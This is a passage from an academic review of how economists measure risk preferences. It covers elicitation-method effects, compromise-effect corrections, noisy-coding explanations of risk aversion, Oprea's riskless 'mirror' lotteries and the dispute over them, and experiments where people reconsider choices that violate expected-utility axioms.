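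The reported estimates cover a much wider range than that interval. Across gains and losses, the middle half of the exponents runs from 0.49 to 0.92. If people gave a 50% chance a weight of exactly one half, the lower exponent would make a 50% chance of £100 worth about £24, and the higher one about £47. These are mostly estimates for whole groups or averages across individuals, so differences between people account for little of the spread.

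The method of asking was the best single predictor of the estimates. Compared with studies that used separate paired choices, exponents were about 0.25 higher in studies that used price lists with sure sums, which means a straighter utility curve. They were about 0.07 higher in studies that asked people to state a matching value directly, and about 0.30 lower in studies that used menus of gambles, but 12 of the 22 menu estimates come from one paper with an unusual design. Price lists also gave more uneven probability weighting.

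Holzmeister and Stefan found the opposite order, with the lowest exponent from the price list and the highest from the menu. Their result is not directly comparable with the meta-analysis, because they fitted expected utility while the meta-analysis covers models with probability weighting. But the conflict suggests that researchers cannot convert an estimate from one method to another by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

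Together, the recorded features of the studies, including the method, country, type of reward and formulas, explained about half of the variation in curvature. The method accounted for about 37% of the explained variation, or roughly 18% of the total. The recorded features explained only about a fifth of the variation in probability weighting. Imai and colleagues warn against treating the differences between methods as causal, since studies that use different methods may also differ in unrecorded ways.

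A researcher can be fairly confident about the direction in which the utility and probability weighting functions bend, but not about how much they bend. From these estimates, Imai and colleagues put the chance that a new study would find diminishing sensitivity to gains at about 95%, and the chance that it would find people responding too weakly to differences in probability at about 99%.

### The pull of the middle row

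If researchers know how a format affects answers, they can include the effect in the model. *Controlling for the Compromise Effect Debiases Estimates of Risk Preference Parameters* (Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) does this for price lists. People tend to switch from the sure sums to the gamble near the middle of a list, whatever sums the researcher has put there. This is a form of the compromise effect, in which options become more attractive when they lie between others.

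One of their lists offered a gamble with a 10% chance of $100 and a 90% chance of $50, which is worth $55 on average. The seven sure sums ran from $57.00 at the top to $53.60 at the bottom. The researchers assigned each of 550 people to one of five versions of the lists. The top and bottom rows were the same in all five, but the sums in the five rows between them moved closer to zero or further from it. Someone drawn to the middle row would therefore look risk averse in one version and risk seeking in another.

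Other lists measured loss aversion. Suppose each row offers a coin toss that loses $50 on tails, and the gain on heads rises from row to row. A person who switches at the middle row appears to have a λ of about 1.2 if that row offers a gain of $60, and about 1.8 if it offers $90.

The model starts from prospect theory. It uses a power value function, a loss aversion parameter, and Prelec's two-parameter weighting function,

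w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a).

It then adds a term for the position of the row. In row i, the person takes the alternative (here, the sure sum) over the fixed gamble if

[U(alternative i) − U(fixed gamble)] / s + cᵢ > ε.

U is the value under prospect theory, and s sets how much differences in value matter compared with noise. The error ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each list has only one draw of ε, so the person switches at most once. The term cᵢ is the pull of row i:

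cᵢ = k₁(i − 4) + k₂(i² − 20).

The numbers 4 and 20 are the averages of i and i² over the seven rows, so the seven pulls sum to zero. Without the pulls, this is an ordinary prospect theory model with a probit choice rule.

Suppose a person values the gamble and the sum in row 2 equally. Without any pull, she takes the sum 50% of the time. If c₂ is 0.3, she takes it 62% of the time, so she is more likely to switch further down the list, nearer the middle. If she is instead indifferent in row 6 and c₆ is −0.3, she takes the sum 38% of the time and tends to switch higher up.

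The model can estimate the pull toward the middle separately from preferences because switching at the middle row implies a different level of risk aversion in different lists. A person with stable preferences and no pull would switch near the top of some lists and near the bottom of others, while a person with a strong pull would switch near the middle of all of them. This estimate would be possible even if everyone saw the same version of the lists, but having five versions makes it possible to check whether the correction works.

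The ordinary model failed this check. Its estimate of λ was 1.75 when the middle rows were furthest from zero and 1.06 when they were closest to it. For losses, its estimates implied risk aversion in one version and risk seeking in another. Once the model included the pull, the estimates of curvature no longer differed significantly between versions. λ still varied slightly, but much less than before, and the estimate for all versions together was 1.31. At the top and bottom of a list, the pull was worth about 17 to 23% of the gamble's monetary value.

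The correction assumes that the pulls cancel out over the list, follow a simple curve, and are the same for everyone. The stable estimates support these assumptions only for lists of this kind. Raw choices cannot provide an independent check, because the versions offered different sums in the rows that moved. As with the skewed sets of prizes, some other error in the ordinary model may have caused part of the shift, and the added terms may have absorbed that part.

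The corrected estimates also conflict with prospect theory's prediction that people are risk seeking about losses. They imply an exponent of 0.55 for gains and 1.11 for losses, which means that people were risk averse about losses. Balcombe and Fraser found a similar result with a standard model of choices between gambles and sure sums. Stable estimates can still be biased if the remaining error is the same in every version.

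Beauchamp and colleagues say that researchers could apply their method to other formats but would have to estimate the pulls again for each one. They did not test whether preferences estimated from lists predict choices made one at a time, and Bouchouicha and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that they do. A pull towards the middle might explain why the fourfold pattern appears so clearly in lists. If the sums run from £0 to £100, switching near £50 makes a person look risk seeking about a 10% chance of £100 and risk averse about a 90% chance. Beauchamp and colleagues' experiment was not suited to testing this, because they had balanced the probabilities so that moving the middle rows would have little net effect on the weighting function.

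### One utility curve from four methods

In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) corrected for probability weighting instead. They asked 47 economics students about large hypothetical sums in French francs and measured each student's utility of money in several ways.

The most important was the tradeoff method. Two options both offer a one-in-three chance of a large prize and otherwise pay a small one. In the first option, the large prize is 5,000 francs and the small one 2,000. In the second, the small prize is only 1,000, and the researchers look for the large prize t₁ that makes up for the difference. Under prospect theory, indifference requires

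w(1/3) × [u(t₁) − u(5,000)] = [1 − w(1/3)] × [u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

The researchers then replace the 5,000 with t₁ and look for the next amount, t₂. The right-hand side does not change, so t₂ must be as far above t₁ in utility as t₁ is above 5,000. Repeating this gives a series of amounts at equal steps of utility, whatever weight the person gives to a one-in-three chance, so the method also works under expected utility. The amount at the sixth step averaged 26,810 francs, or about $4,500.

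In another method, the students judged which of two increases in money mattered more to them, such as a rise from 5,000 to 6,800 francs or one from 6,800 to 14,800. They faced no gambles and did not choose which option to receive. Economists have mostly dismissed such judgments as introspection. For 34 of the students, the researchers also estimated utility from certainty equivalents, using some gambles with a one-in-three chance of the better prize and others with a two-in-three chance.

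| Method | Median α under expected utility | Median α after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tradeoff method | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Judged importance of increases | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Certainty equivalents, one-in-three chance | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Certainty equivalents, two-in-three chance | −0.33 | 0.77 |

Under expected utility, the method with a two-in-three chance conflicts with the others. Its negative exponent implies extreme caution (for negative exponents, the utility function is −x^α). For the correction, Abdellaoui and colleagues used typical weights from earlier research: 1/3 for a one-in-three chance and 0.51 for a two-in-three chance. The correction changes only the last row of the table, and the remaining differences between the methods are not statistically significant.

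With the correction, the students' valuations agree better with the tradeoff method. On average, students valued a two-in-three chance of the top amount (otherwise 5,000 francs) at 13,329 francs. Under expected utility, that sum should be two thirds of the way up the utility scale, but the tradeoff method had placed 18,023 francs there. If the two-in-three chance gets a weight of 0.51 instead, the sum should be about halfway up, where the tradeoff method had placed 14,244 francs.

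This evidence is stronger than a good fit from a more flexible model would be, because the researchers did not choose the weights to make the methods agree. But the correction assumes that everyone has the same weighting function, and with 34 students the tests could have missed moderate differences. The methods were also not fully independent. The students always completed the tradeoff questions first, and the researchers used their answers to set the amounts in the other tasks.

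The agreement between judgments and choices may not extend to losses, which the experiment did not include. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, tested prospect theory's prediction that utility curves bend in opposite directions for gains and losses. They did not find this pattern in choices without risk.

Abdellaoui and colleagues tried the correction on two more formats. It worked for certainty equivalents with other probabilities, from one in six to five in six, but failed for lottery equivalents. In that format, a person states the chance of a smaller prize that would be as good as a 75% chance of the top prize. These answers already disagreed somewhat with the others under expected utility, and correcting for probability weighting increased the disagreement.

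The lottery equivalents were noisier, and the researchers suggest that people pay too much attention to probabilities when they have to answer with one. Similarly, one explanation of preference reversals is that naming a price draws attention to the money. Prospect theory's weighting function cannot correct for either effect, because it gives a 75% chance the same weight whether the person answers with a choice, a price or a probability.

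## Risk aversion that may come from misperceived numbers

A person whose answers change with the format of the question may be working from a rough impression of the numbers that varies with the task. Her utility of money could then be a straight line even though her choices suggest a curve.

### A straight line that looks curved

*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) developed this idea to explain why people turn down small bets with favourable odds. If utility depends smoothly on total wealth, a person should be almost risk neutral about a few dollars. Matthew Rabin pointed out in 2000 that a utility curve bent enough to explain caution over small bets would also make people refuse extremely good bets with moderately large losses. Applying the curve to the prizes alone avoids this problem, but doesn't explain why people would ignore the rest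 of their wealth.

Khaw and colleagues base their proposed explanation on research into how people perceive numbers. When people estimate the number of dots in a cloud without counting, their errors grow in proportion to the number of dots. They also overestimate small clouds and underestimate large ones, and what counts as large depends on the range of clouds in the experiment. Written numbers seem to give people a similar rough impression alongside the exact value, since people take longer to say which of two numerals is larger when the two are close. People can easily tell a sure $20 from a sure $22, but they may rely on rough impressions when they weigh up a gamble without calculating its value.

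In the model, a person chooses between a sure sum C and a chance p of winning X, and wants to earn as much as possible on average. Her utility is therefore linear. Each amount gives her a signal equal to its logarithm plus a random error with standard deviation ν. She also has expectations about the amounts she is likely to meet, whose logarithms have a standard deviation of σ around their usual value. She combines the two by Bayes' rule, giving the signal a weight of

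k = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

and the usual value a weight of 1 − k. This pulls large amounts down towards the usual ones and small amounts up. When the signals happen to be accurate, her estimate of each amount is proportional to that amount raised to the power k. She is then indifferent when

C^k = p × X^k.

A person with linear utility who perceives the amounts with noise would be indifferent at the same point as a person who perceives them perfectly but has the utility curve u(x) = x^k. Any noise makes k less than 1, so the person with linear utility looks risk averse.

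Suppose a woman with linear utility considers a 50% chance of £100. The sums she expects centre on £50, with about two thirds of them between £25 and £100 (σ = 0.7). The table shows what happens at different levels of noise when her signals are accurate.

| Noise (ν) | k, or fitted α | Her estimate of £100 | Her estimate of £40 | Her certainty equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | £100 | £40 | £50 |
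| 0.2 | 0.92 | £97 | £41 | £47 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | £90 | £45 | £40 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | £78 | £52 | £20 |

With noise of 0.4, she estimates the £100 at about £90 and a sure £40 at about £45. Half of £90 is £45, so she is indifferent. A researcher who assumed she had read the numbers correctly would estimate an α of about 0.75 and conclude that she dislikes risk. Yet she is following the rule that earns her the most on average, given how imprecise her signals are. The sure sum she would accept stays the same fraction of the prize when the stakes are small, which solves Rabin's puzzle.

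### Telling noise from taste

The model predicts that choices depend only on the ratio of the prize to the sure sum. Khaw and colleagues tested this with 20 Columbia University students, who each made several hundred choices between a sure sum and a 58% chance of winning up to four times as much. The sure sums ranged from $5.55 to $31.40. The researchers avoided round numbers to discourage exact arithmetic. Multiplying both amounts by the same factor made little difference, except at the highest sure sum. When the researchers fitted each student's choices separately, a model that used only the ratio predicted held-out choices much better than one with a separate curve for each sure sum.

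But Luce's choice rule with a power utility curve makes the same prediction about ratios. Under that rule, the log odds of gambling are

γ × [ln p + α × ln(X/C)].

The noisy-coding model replaces α with k and γ with 1/(√2 × kν), and turns the result into a probability with a normal curve instead of a logistic one. If the errors in the taste-based model are also normal, the two models predict the same choice probabilities for every α below 1, so even unlimited choices of this kind could not show whether the woman dislikes risk or misperceives money.

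If risk aversion comes from noisy coding, extra noise should make a person both less consistent and more cautious, whereas a taste for safety need not be related to consistency. In the experiment, students whose choices were more random did tend to be more risk averse. This is weak evidence on its own, because Bhatia and Loomes's simulations showed that a wrong model of noise can distort estimates of risk aversion. Garcia and colleagues provided stronger evidence when they repeated the experiment in 2018 and separately measured how precisely people represented numbers. People with less precise representations made more random and more risk-averse choices. Other researchers have found that people become more risk averse when a second task occupies their attention.

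### Precision for familiar amounts

Noise can vary with the amount. Efficient coding is the principle that the brain, which has limited capacity, represents values it encounters often more precisely than rare ones. Someone who mostly sees prizes between £10 and £30 should easily distinguish £20 from £25 but have only a vague sense of how £400 differs from £450.

Suppose the woman in the example becomes familiar with large prizes, so that her noise for the £100 falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while everything else stays the same. Her estimate of the £100 rises from £90 to £97, and her certainty equivalent for the gamble rises from £40 to £44, so she will take more risks even though she values money the same way as before.

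In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, Frydman and Jin (2020) tested this in two preregistered laboratory experiments that varied how often people saw different payoffs. In the first, people's risk taking responded more strongly to differences among the payoffs they had seen more often. They were then paid to say which of two numbers was larger, with no gambles involved, and were faster and more accurate with the numbers they had seen more often. In the second experiment, making large payoffs more common led people to take more risk. The number task matters most for distinguishing misperception from a change in taste, because a change in taste would not make people better at comparing numbers.

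Decision by sampling also predicts that recently seen amounts change choices, but Forsgren and colleagues' training experiment found no such effect. That result is a problem for efficient coding too, since Frydman and Jin's theory implies that the curvature of the value function shifts with recent payoffs. But efficient coding, unlike decision by sampling, concerns how finely people distinguish amounts, so experience could make them more responsive to differences in prizes without changing how often they gamble overall. Forsgren and colleagues would probably have missed such an effect, because they measured how often people took the riskier option and how strongly they preferred it. They should still have been able to detect an increase in risk taking like the one in the second experiment.

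Noise in the amounts alone also cannot explain why people overvalue long shots. With noise of 0.4, the woman would value a 10% chance of £100 at less than £5. The theory can explain the whole fourfold pattern only if people perceive probabilities imprecisely as well. Frydman and Jin, in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, found that people's valuations responded more to differences among the probabilities they expected to meet often. The weighting function may therefore depend on experience too.

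### Lotteries with the risk removed

If people misjudge lotteries because the numbers are hard to combine, they should make similar errors when the numbers are the same but the outcome is certain. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by describing each lottery as 100 boxes of money, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. For the lottery, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. For its "deterministic mirror", the computer paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Valuing that mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

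In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors, in random order, using price lists. Most of the lotteries offered gains or losses of $25 at probabilities from 10% to 90%. Two measured loss aversion by the gain participants required to make up for an even chance of losing $10 or $15.

The mirrors produced the same patterns as the lotteries. People overvalued mirrors in which 10 boxes contained $25 and undervalued mirrors in which 90 did, and the pattern reversed for losses. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong, although nobody who answered as if loss averse could lose money on these mirrors. People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed them in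 lotteries but not in mirrors.

Simplifying the arithmetic by using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so Oprea doubts that the calculation was the obstacle. He suggests that people avoid the effort of working out how to value the options and use a shortcut. The patterns were stronger in people who answered quickly or gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions. Among 113 students given five times the incentives, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both lotteries and mirrors, and it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was 54% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

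Oprea also asked some people to state a price instead of using a list. Changing the method affected valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, and it affected lotteries and mirrors in nearly the same way. Some differences between elicitation methods may therefore have little to do with attitudes to risk.

### Confusion about the mirrors

Mirrors resemble lotteries so closely that participants might have confused the two. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the remaining 25%, the median valuations of the mirrors equalled their payouts, while the median valuations of the lotteries followed prospect theory.

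On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, one of the critics, argued that careless answers could produce the pattern without any common shortcut. On a list from $0 to $25, someone who picks a row at random will usually overvalue a prospect worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50. If she is careless with both lotteries and mirrors, her errors in the two will also be correlated. About 21% of Oprea's participants valued a plainly worse prospect above a better one, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among those who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% did so.

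Oprea (2025) showed in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that among people with no comprehension errors, the average valuations of mirrors still followed the pattern, and lotteries and mirrors were still correlated. He also objected to using the comprehension questions to measure confusion, because they were meant to teach the payment rule and participants had to correct each mistake before continuing. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first and last questions about the rule. People who made more errors in training also showed stronger patterns in the lotteries, and mistaking mirrors for lotteries would not explain this.

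The reply makes it less likely that most participants thought the mirrors were risky, but it does not rule out careless answering. Averages are sensitive to the lopsided errors that Simonsohn described. Oprea reports that about 75% of the deviations from a mirror's true value went in the direction prospect theory predicts. Random choices from a list could produce a similar share, since three quarters of the amounts between $0 and $25 are above the value of a mirror with 25 winning boxes. The typical participant with no comprehension errors valued mirrors correctly, and the dispute is largely about how to interpret the other participants' errors.

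Choices between two options are a better test, because random answers push the results towards 50–50 instead of towards the fourfold pattern. The evidence from such choices conflicts. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found that people chose almost identically with lotteries and mirrors. Simonsohn reports that George Wu, another of the critics, found large differences between the two. Wu's participants were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

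A much larger set of experiments, with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, supports the critics. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) studied risk aversion over small stakes and the common ratio effect, using both risky choices and similar choices without risk. To prevent confusion, they emphasized that the second kind involved no risk, and they checked whether each person had understood each choice. Among people who were not confused, both patterns remained strong in the risky choices but were much weaker in the riskless ones. Further analysis suggested that the remaining similarity did not come from errors common to both kinds of choice.

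This does not prove that the risky choices reflected people's tastes. Bernheim and colleagues also found that their checks of understanding missed many objectively wrong choices in the riskless tasks, so people can understand a question and still answer it badly. The researchers could not identify such errors by asking people how confident they were, because people often reported low confidence when they were nearly indifferent or did not know how a gamble would turn out, rather than because they thought they had chosen badly.

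Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that mirrors can produce the pattern but disputes what this implies. Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory partly on general principles of perception, and expected it to describe choices that people would not endorse on reflection. Finding the same pattern without risk would therefore support Kahneman and Tversky's description of behaviour. Much of this disagreement arises because Oprea uses "preference" to mean what is good for a person, while economists usually use it to mean whatever her choices reveal. Oprea claims only that valuations of lotteries are an unreliable guide to people's attitudes to risk, not that people have no such attitudes.

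### A curve that depends on the task

If noisy coding is correct, the fitted exponent depends on how precisely a person perceives the amounts and on which amounts she expects, so it may not predict what she would do with a calculator or after a week of dealing with larger sums. Suppose the woman with noise of 0.4 comes to expect a narrower range of sums, so that σ falls from 0.7 to 0.35. Her certainty equivalent for the 50% chance of £100 then falls from £40 to £20. But under efficient coding, a narrower range should also make her perception more precise. If the noise halves too, k stays the same, so she is as cautious as before, but her choices are more consistent.

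Measured risk attitudes can also depend on how the question is asked. In the model that Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) present in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, the size of the stakes affects risk attitudes more when people put a price on a gamble than when they choose between two options. A researcher could then find two different utility curves for a person whose preferences are the same in both tasks.

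Even noise that does not bias perception can make two methods give different results. A person who prefers the safer of two gambles might choose it 90% of the time, but give valuations that favour it only 60% of the time because pricing is harder. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out which differences between choices and valuations are compatible with stable preferences. They applied the result to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 newer ones in which the same people had done both tasks. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, they could statistically reject stable preferences in only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second.

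A more powerful test, which used each person's answers in both tasks, rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. People were more cautious when choosing than when valuing in roughly half of the groups and less cautious in the rest, whereas earlier researchers had usually found more caution in choices. The test assumes that noise is symmetrical and doesn't bias the measurements, so a rejection could mean either that preferences changed between tasks or that noise biases perception, as Khaw and colleagues propose.

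Telling people a gamble's expected value is one way to test whether their caution comes from misperception or taste. Someone with linear utility has no reason to accept £40 in place of a 50% chance of £100 once she knows that the gamble pays £50 on average. Oprea cites several studies in which showing people the expected value barely changed how they evaluated lotteries. This is evidence against the simplest version of the misperception theory, in which people want only to maximize their average winnings. Oprea's broader account can accommodate this result, because a person who knows the average still has to work out how much she minds the risk. A more informative experiment would first measure how precisely each person compares numbers, then show everyone the expected values. If misperception causes the caution, the people with the least precise perception should change their choices the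 most.

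## What people choose when shown their own contradictions

When no single utility function fits a person's answers, researchers usually decide whether to attribute the conflict to her preferences, her errors or their model. They could also show her two conflicting answers side by side and ask whether she wants to change either. If she changes one, the original answer may have been a mistake, but if she keeps both, the theory may be wrong about what she wants.

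### Reconsidering retirement plans

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell University students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. In one version, a student could lock in $100,000 a year at age 35 or take a risk. If she took the risk, she had an even chance of being in a good or a bad position at age 50, when she had to choose again. In the bad position, she could take $72,000 a year or an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. In the good one, she could take $150,000 or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000.

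The students saw these plans in seven displays. One showed the two stages of chance separately, while another gave only the final probabilities. For example, someone who takes the second risk only in the bad position has a 50% chance of $150,000 and a 25% chance each of $108,000 and $52,000. Under expected utility, the display should not matter, but in one comparison, 25% of students chose a plan when they saw its stages and 43% chose it when they saw the final probabilities.

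Under the independence axiom, a person who prefers one gamble to another should keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third gamble. The axiom is hard to explain to people who have not studied it, so the researchers broke it into six small steps, each requiring only that people choose the same way in two similar displays. Students could then judge each step without hearing a defence of the theory.

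After the first round of choices, the computer showed each student her conflicting pairs and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. If she said no, she could pick one answer for both or change her mind and leave her choices as they were. The computer also showed her about as many consistent pairs, to check whether students would change their answers simply because they were asked. Some weeks later, 237 students returned and repeated the procedure.

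These students made 46% of the conflicting pairs consistent but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible number at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

Reconsideration did not reduce violations of one step, the requirement that a choice at 50 not depend on whether the student turned down the safe income at 35. The inconsistency rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some students may care about what they gave up, but turning down the safe income made about as many students more cautious as less cautious.

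Students did not generally revise towards the answers they had given in the simpler displays. Their choices became slightly riskier, but their estimated risk aversion did not change systematically. The fitted model assumed expected utility with a power curve and estimated their average risk aversion, ω (= 1 − α), at about 0.67. Only people with an ω above about 1.6 should have avoided the gambles, so the model treated most cautious choices as errors. The estimated variance of these errors fell by about 70% after students revised their choices. Benjamin and colleagues warn that this interpretation depends on the model being correct. A different model might treat the same revisions as a change in risk aversion.

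### Choosing rules as well as gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, could have a rule determine their choice or choose for themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A when the options were A and C. To detect people who would accept any rule, they also offered the opposite of each one, such as a rule that would give the same person C instead. All the choices could affect participants' pay.

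People accepted the six axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. But accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to obey it. Those who had accepted one violated it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then showed people each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the gambles they had chosen. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table leaves out the few cases in which people did both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

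| Accepted rule | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if A is chosen from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: choose the gamble with better chances of a high prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |
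| Opposites of the axioms | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The overall result suggests that people often regard their violations as mistakes, but the evidence is weaker for independence. In an online experiment with 500 people, 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted its opposite. Yet when people had accepted either rule and then broken it, they changed their gambles to follow the rule in 31% of cases. Their revisions are therefore little evidence of whether they approved of independence in particular.

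In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found robust evidence that people treated violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. In a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, they confirmed the original pattern, but with smaller effects. These two axioms help give a person a consistent ranking, but expected utility also requires independence. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more complex axioms even when someone points them out.

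Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and reached the opposite conclusion. They left out the opposite rules, which may have made the axioms look more attractive by comparison. They also let everyone revise their choices, including people who had declined an axiom, and displayed the gambles so that people could see which prizes they might miss. In this example, the same random number determines the outcome of both gambles:

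| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but A offers a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%, so A dominates B. But with A, there is a 20% chance of getting nothing when B would have paid €30, and someone might choose B to avoid that regret.

The main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and obeying the axiom, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting and still violating it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. When the researchers excluded people who had initially declined the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. Much of the disagreement between the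 two studies therefore comes from counting different people's violations.

"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these cases, since a person who misunderstood an axiom, declined it and then changed nothing would also be counted. Intent is hard to distinguish from misunderstanding in the dominance results, for example. About half the participants violated dominance at least once, but none of 112 other people did when a simpler display listed each gamble's prizes and probabilities. That display removed a reason for regret, since people could no longer see which prizes they might miss, but it also made the better gamble easier to spot.

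### Revised choices as true preferences

Leonard Savage violated his own theory when Maurice Allais gave him a pair of choices. On reflection he changed one of his answers, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". On this view, a person's considered answer reveals what she really prefers, even if her first answer did not.

Benjamin and colleagues hold a cautious version of this view. They want to know what a person would prefer after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning, and they assume that revised choices come closer to this than first choices do. In the first version of their paper, they relate this to reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy of adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they agree. But they do not trust every revision. If someone who planned to save changes her mind when a tempting purchase comes within reach, her earlier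 choice may be the better guide.

The main worry is that people revise their choices because they feel pressure to be consistent. The pairs that already agreed can't rule this out, because they gave students no contradiction to explain. When a pair conflicted, students read that they had chosen one option "but" had chosen the other elsewhere. Benjamin and colleagues later recommended replacing "but" with "and", since "but" suggests a mistake. Students attributed only about 1% of their revisions to choosing what the experimenters wanted, although people may not notice or admit such pressure.

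Older experiments tried to balance the pressure by giving people arguments on both sides. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants found the argument against the independence axiom more compelling than the argument for it, even in a version of Allais's problem where most had made choices that satisfied the axiom. People's approval of an axiom therefore depends partly on how a researcher presents it.

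Even sincere revision may not uncover a stable preference. A student who chose the safe plan in one display and the risky plan in another can become consistent by choosing either plan in both. If she is discovering what she prefers, she should reach the same answer when she repeats the exercise weeks later. Among students who faced the same sums in both sessions, first choices matched across sessions 72.5% of the time and revised choices 77.7%. Revision seems to have removed some noise, but more than a fifth of revised choices still differed.

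### Keeping only the rankings that hold in every frame

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge a person's welfare without assuming she has a hidden true preference. They distinguish the menu from the frame, which includes features such as wording or display that should not affect how good the options are. An option x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the frame or what else is on the menu. If she sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, the criterion does not rank them.

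Suppose a woman compares £30 for sure, £10 for sure and a bet with a 25% chance of £150. In one frame she is told that the chance is 25%, and in the other that she wins if two coin tosses both come up heads, which has the same probability.

| Options | Choice when the bet is a 25% chance | Choice when the bet is two coin tosses | Robust ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £30 or the bet | £30 | The bet | None |
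| £30 or £10 | £30 | £30 | £30 above £10 |
| The bet or £10 | The bet | The bet | The bet above £10 |

The frame reverses her preference in one pair of options but not in the others. If all three options are available, the criterion rules out £10 but does not determine whether she should take £30 or the bet.

A robust ranking can be incomplete, but it can't contain a cycle. If A were ranked above B, B above C and C above A, the person could never choose any of them from a menu of all three. Since she has to choose something, at least one of these rankings must be false.

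Bernheim and Rangel also allow researchers to disregard choices that rest on a misunderstanding. If the woman believed that two heads had a 50% chance, a researcher could drop her answers in the coin-toss frame. Her remaining answers rank £30 above the bet and the bet above £10, which completes the order. Benjamin and colleagues describe their method as an application of this approach that counts only choices people make with full deliberation and an understanding of the axiom. But it can be hard to tell which choices to drop. In the large experiments on risky and riskless choices that Bernheim later ran with other colleagues, checks of understanding missed many choices that were objectively wrong.

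Without such exclusions, the ranking may be too incomplete to guide a decision. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, the average value of a 25% chance of £50 was £6.55 when inferred from people's choices and £18.32 when they stated it. For someone with those two values, the criterion would rank the bet above any sum under £6.55 and below any sum over £18.32, but it would not help her decide whether to give up the bet for £10.

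Random errors make the ranking even less complete. A person who chooses her preferred option 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row. A single error removes the ranking between two options, so more data can leave the researcher with fewer conclusions. The researcher could require a large majority of choices to agree instead of all of them, but would then have to decide how large. But with too few frames, a ranking may look robust only because nobody has tried the frame that would reverse it.

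### One person with several utility functions

A single utility function can't represent an incomplete order, because it gives each option a number and any two numbers can be compared. A set of utility functions can represent one, with one option ranking above another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. If the functions order two options differently, those options have no ranking.

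Two utility functions are enough for the woman choosing between £30, £10 and the bet. Both assign 0 to nothing, 0.1 to £10 and 1 to £150, so the bet has an expected utility of 0.25. The first assigns 0.4 to £30 and the second assigns 0.2. Both rank £30 and the bet above £10, but only the first ranks £30 above the bet.

Kobayashi and Lucia use the same representation for violations of independence. They keep a person's preference for one gamble over another only if it holds when both are mixed with any third gamble in the same proportions. In the common ratio effect, for example, many people who prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 reverse their choice when both options are mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so their original preference doesn't hold.

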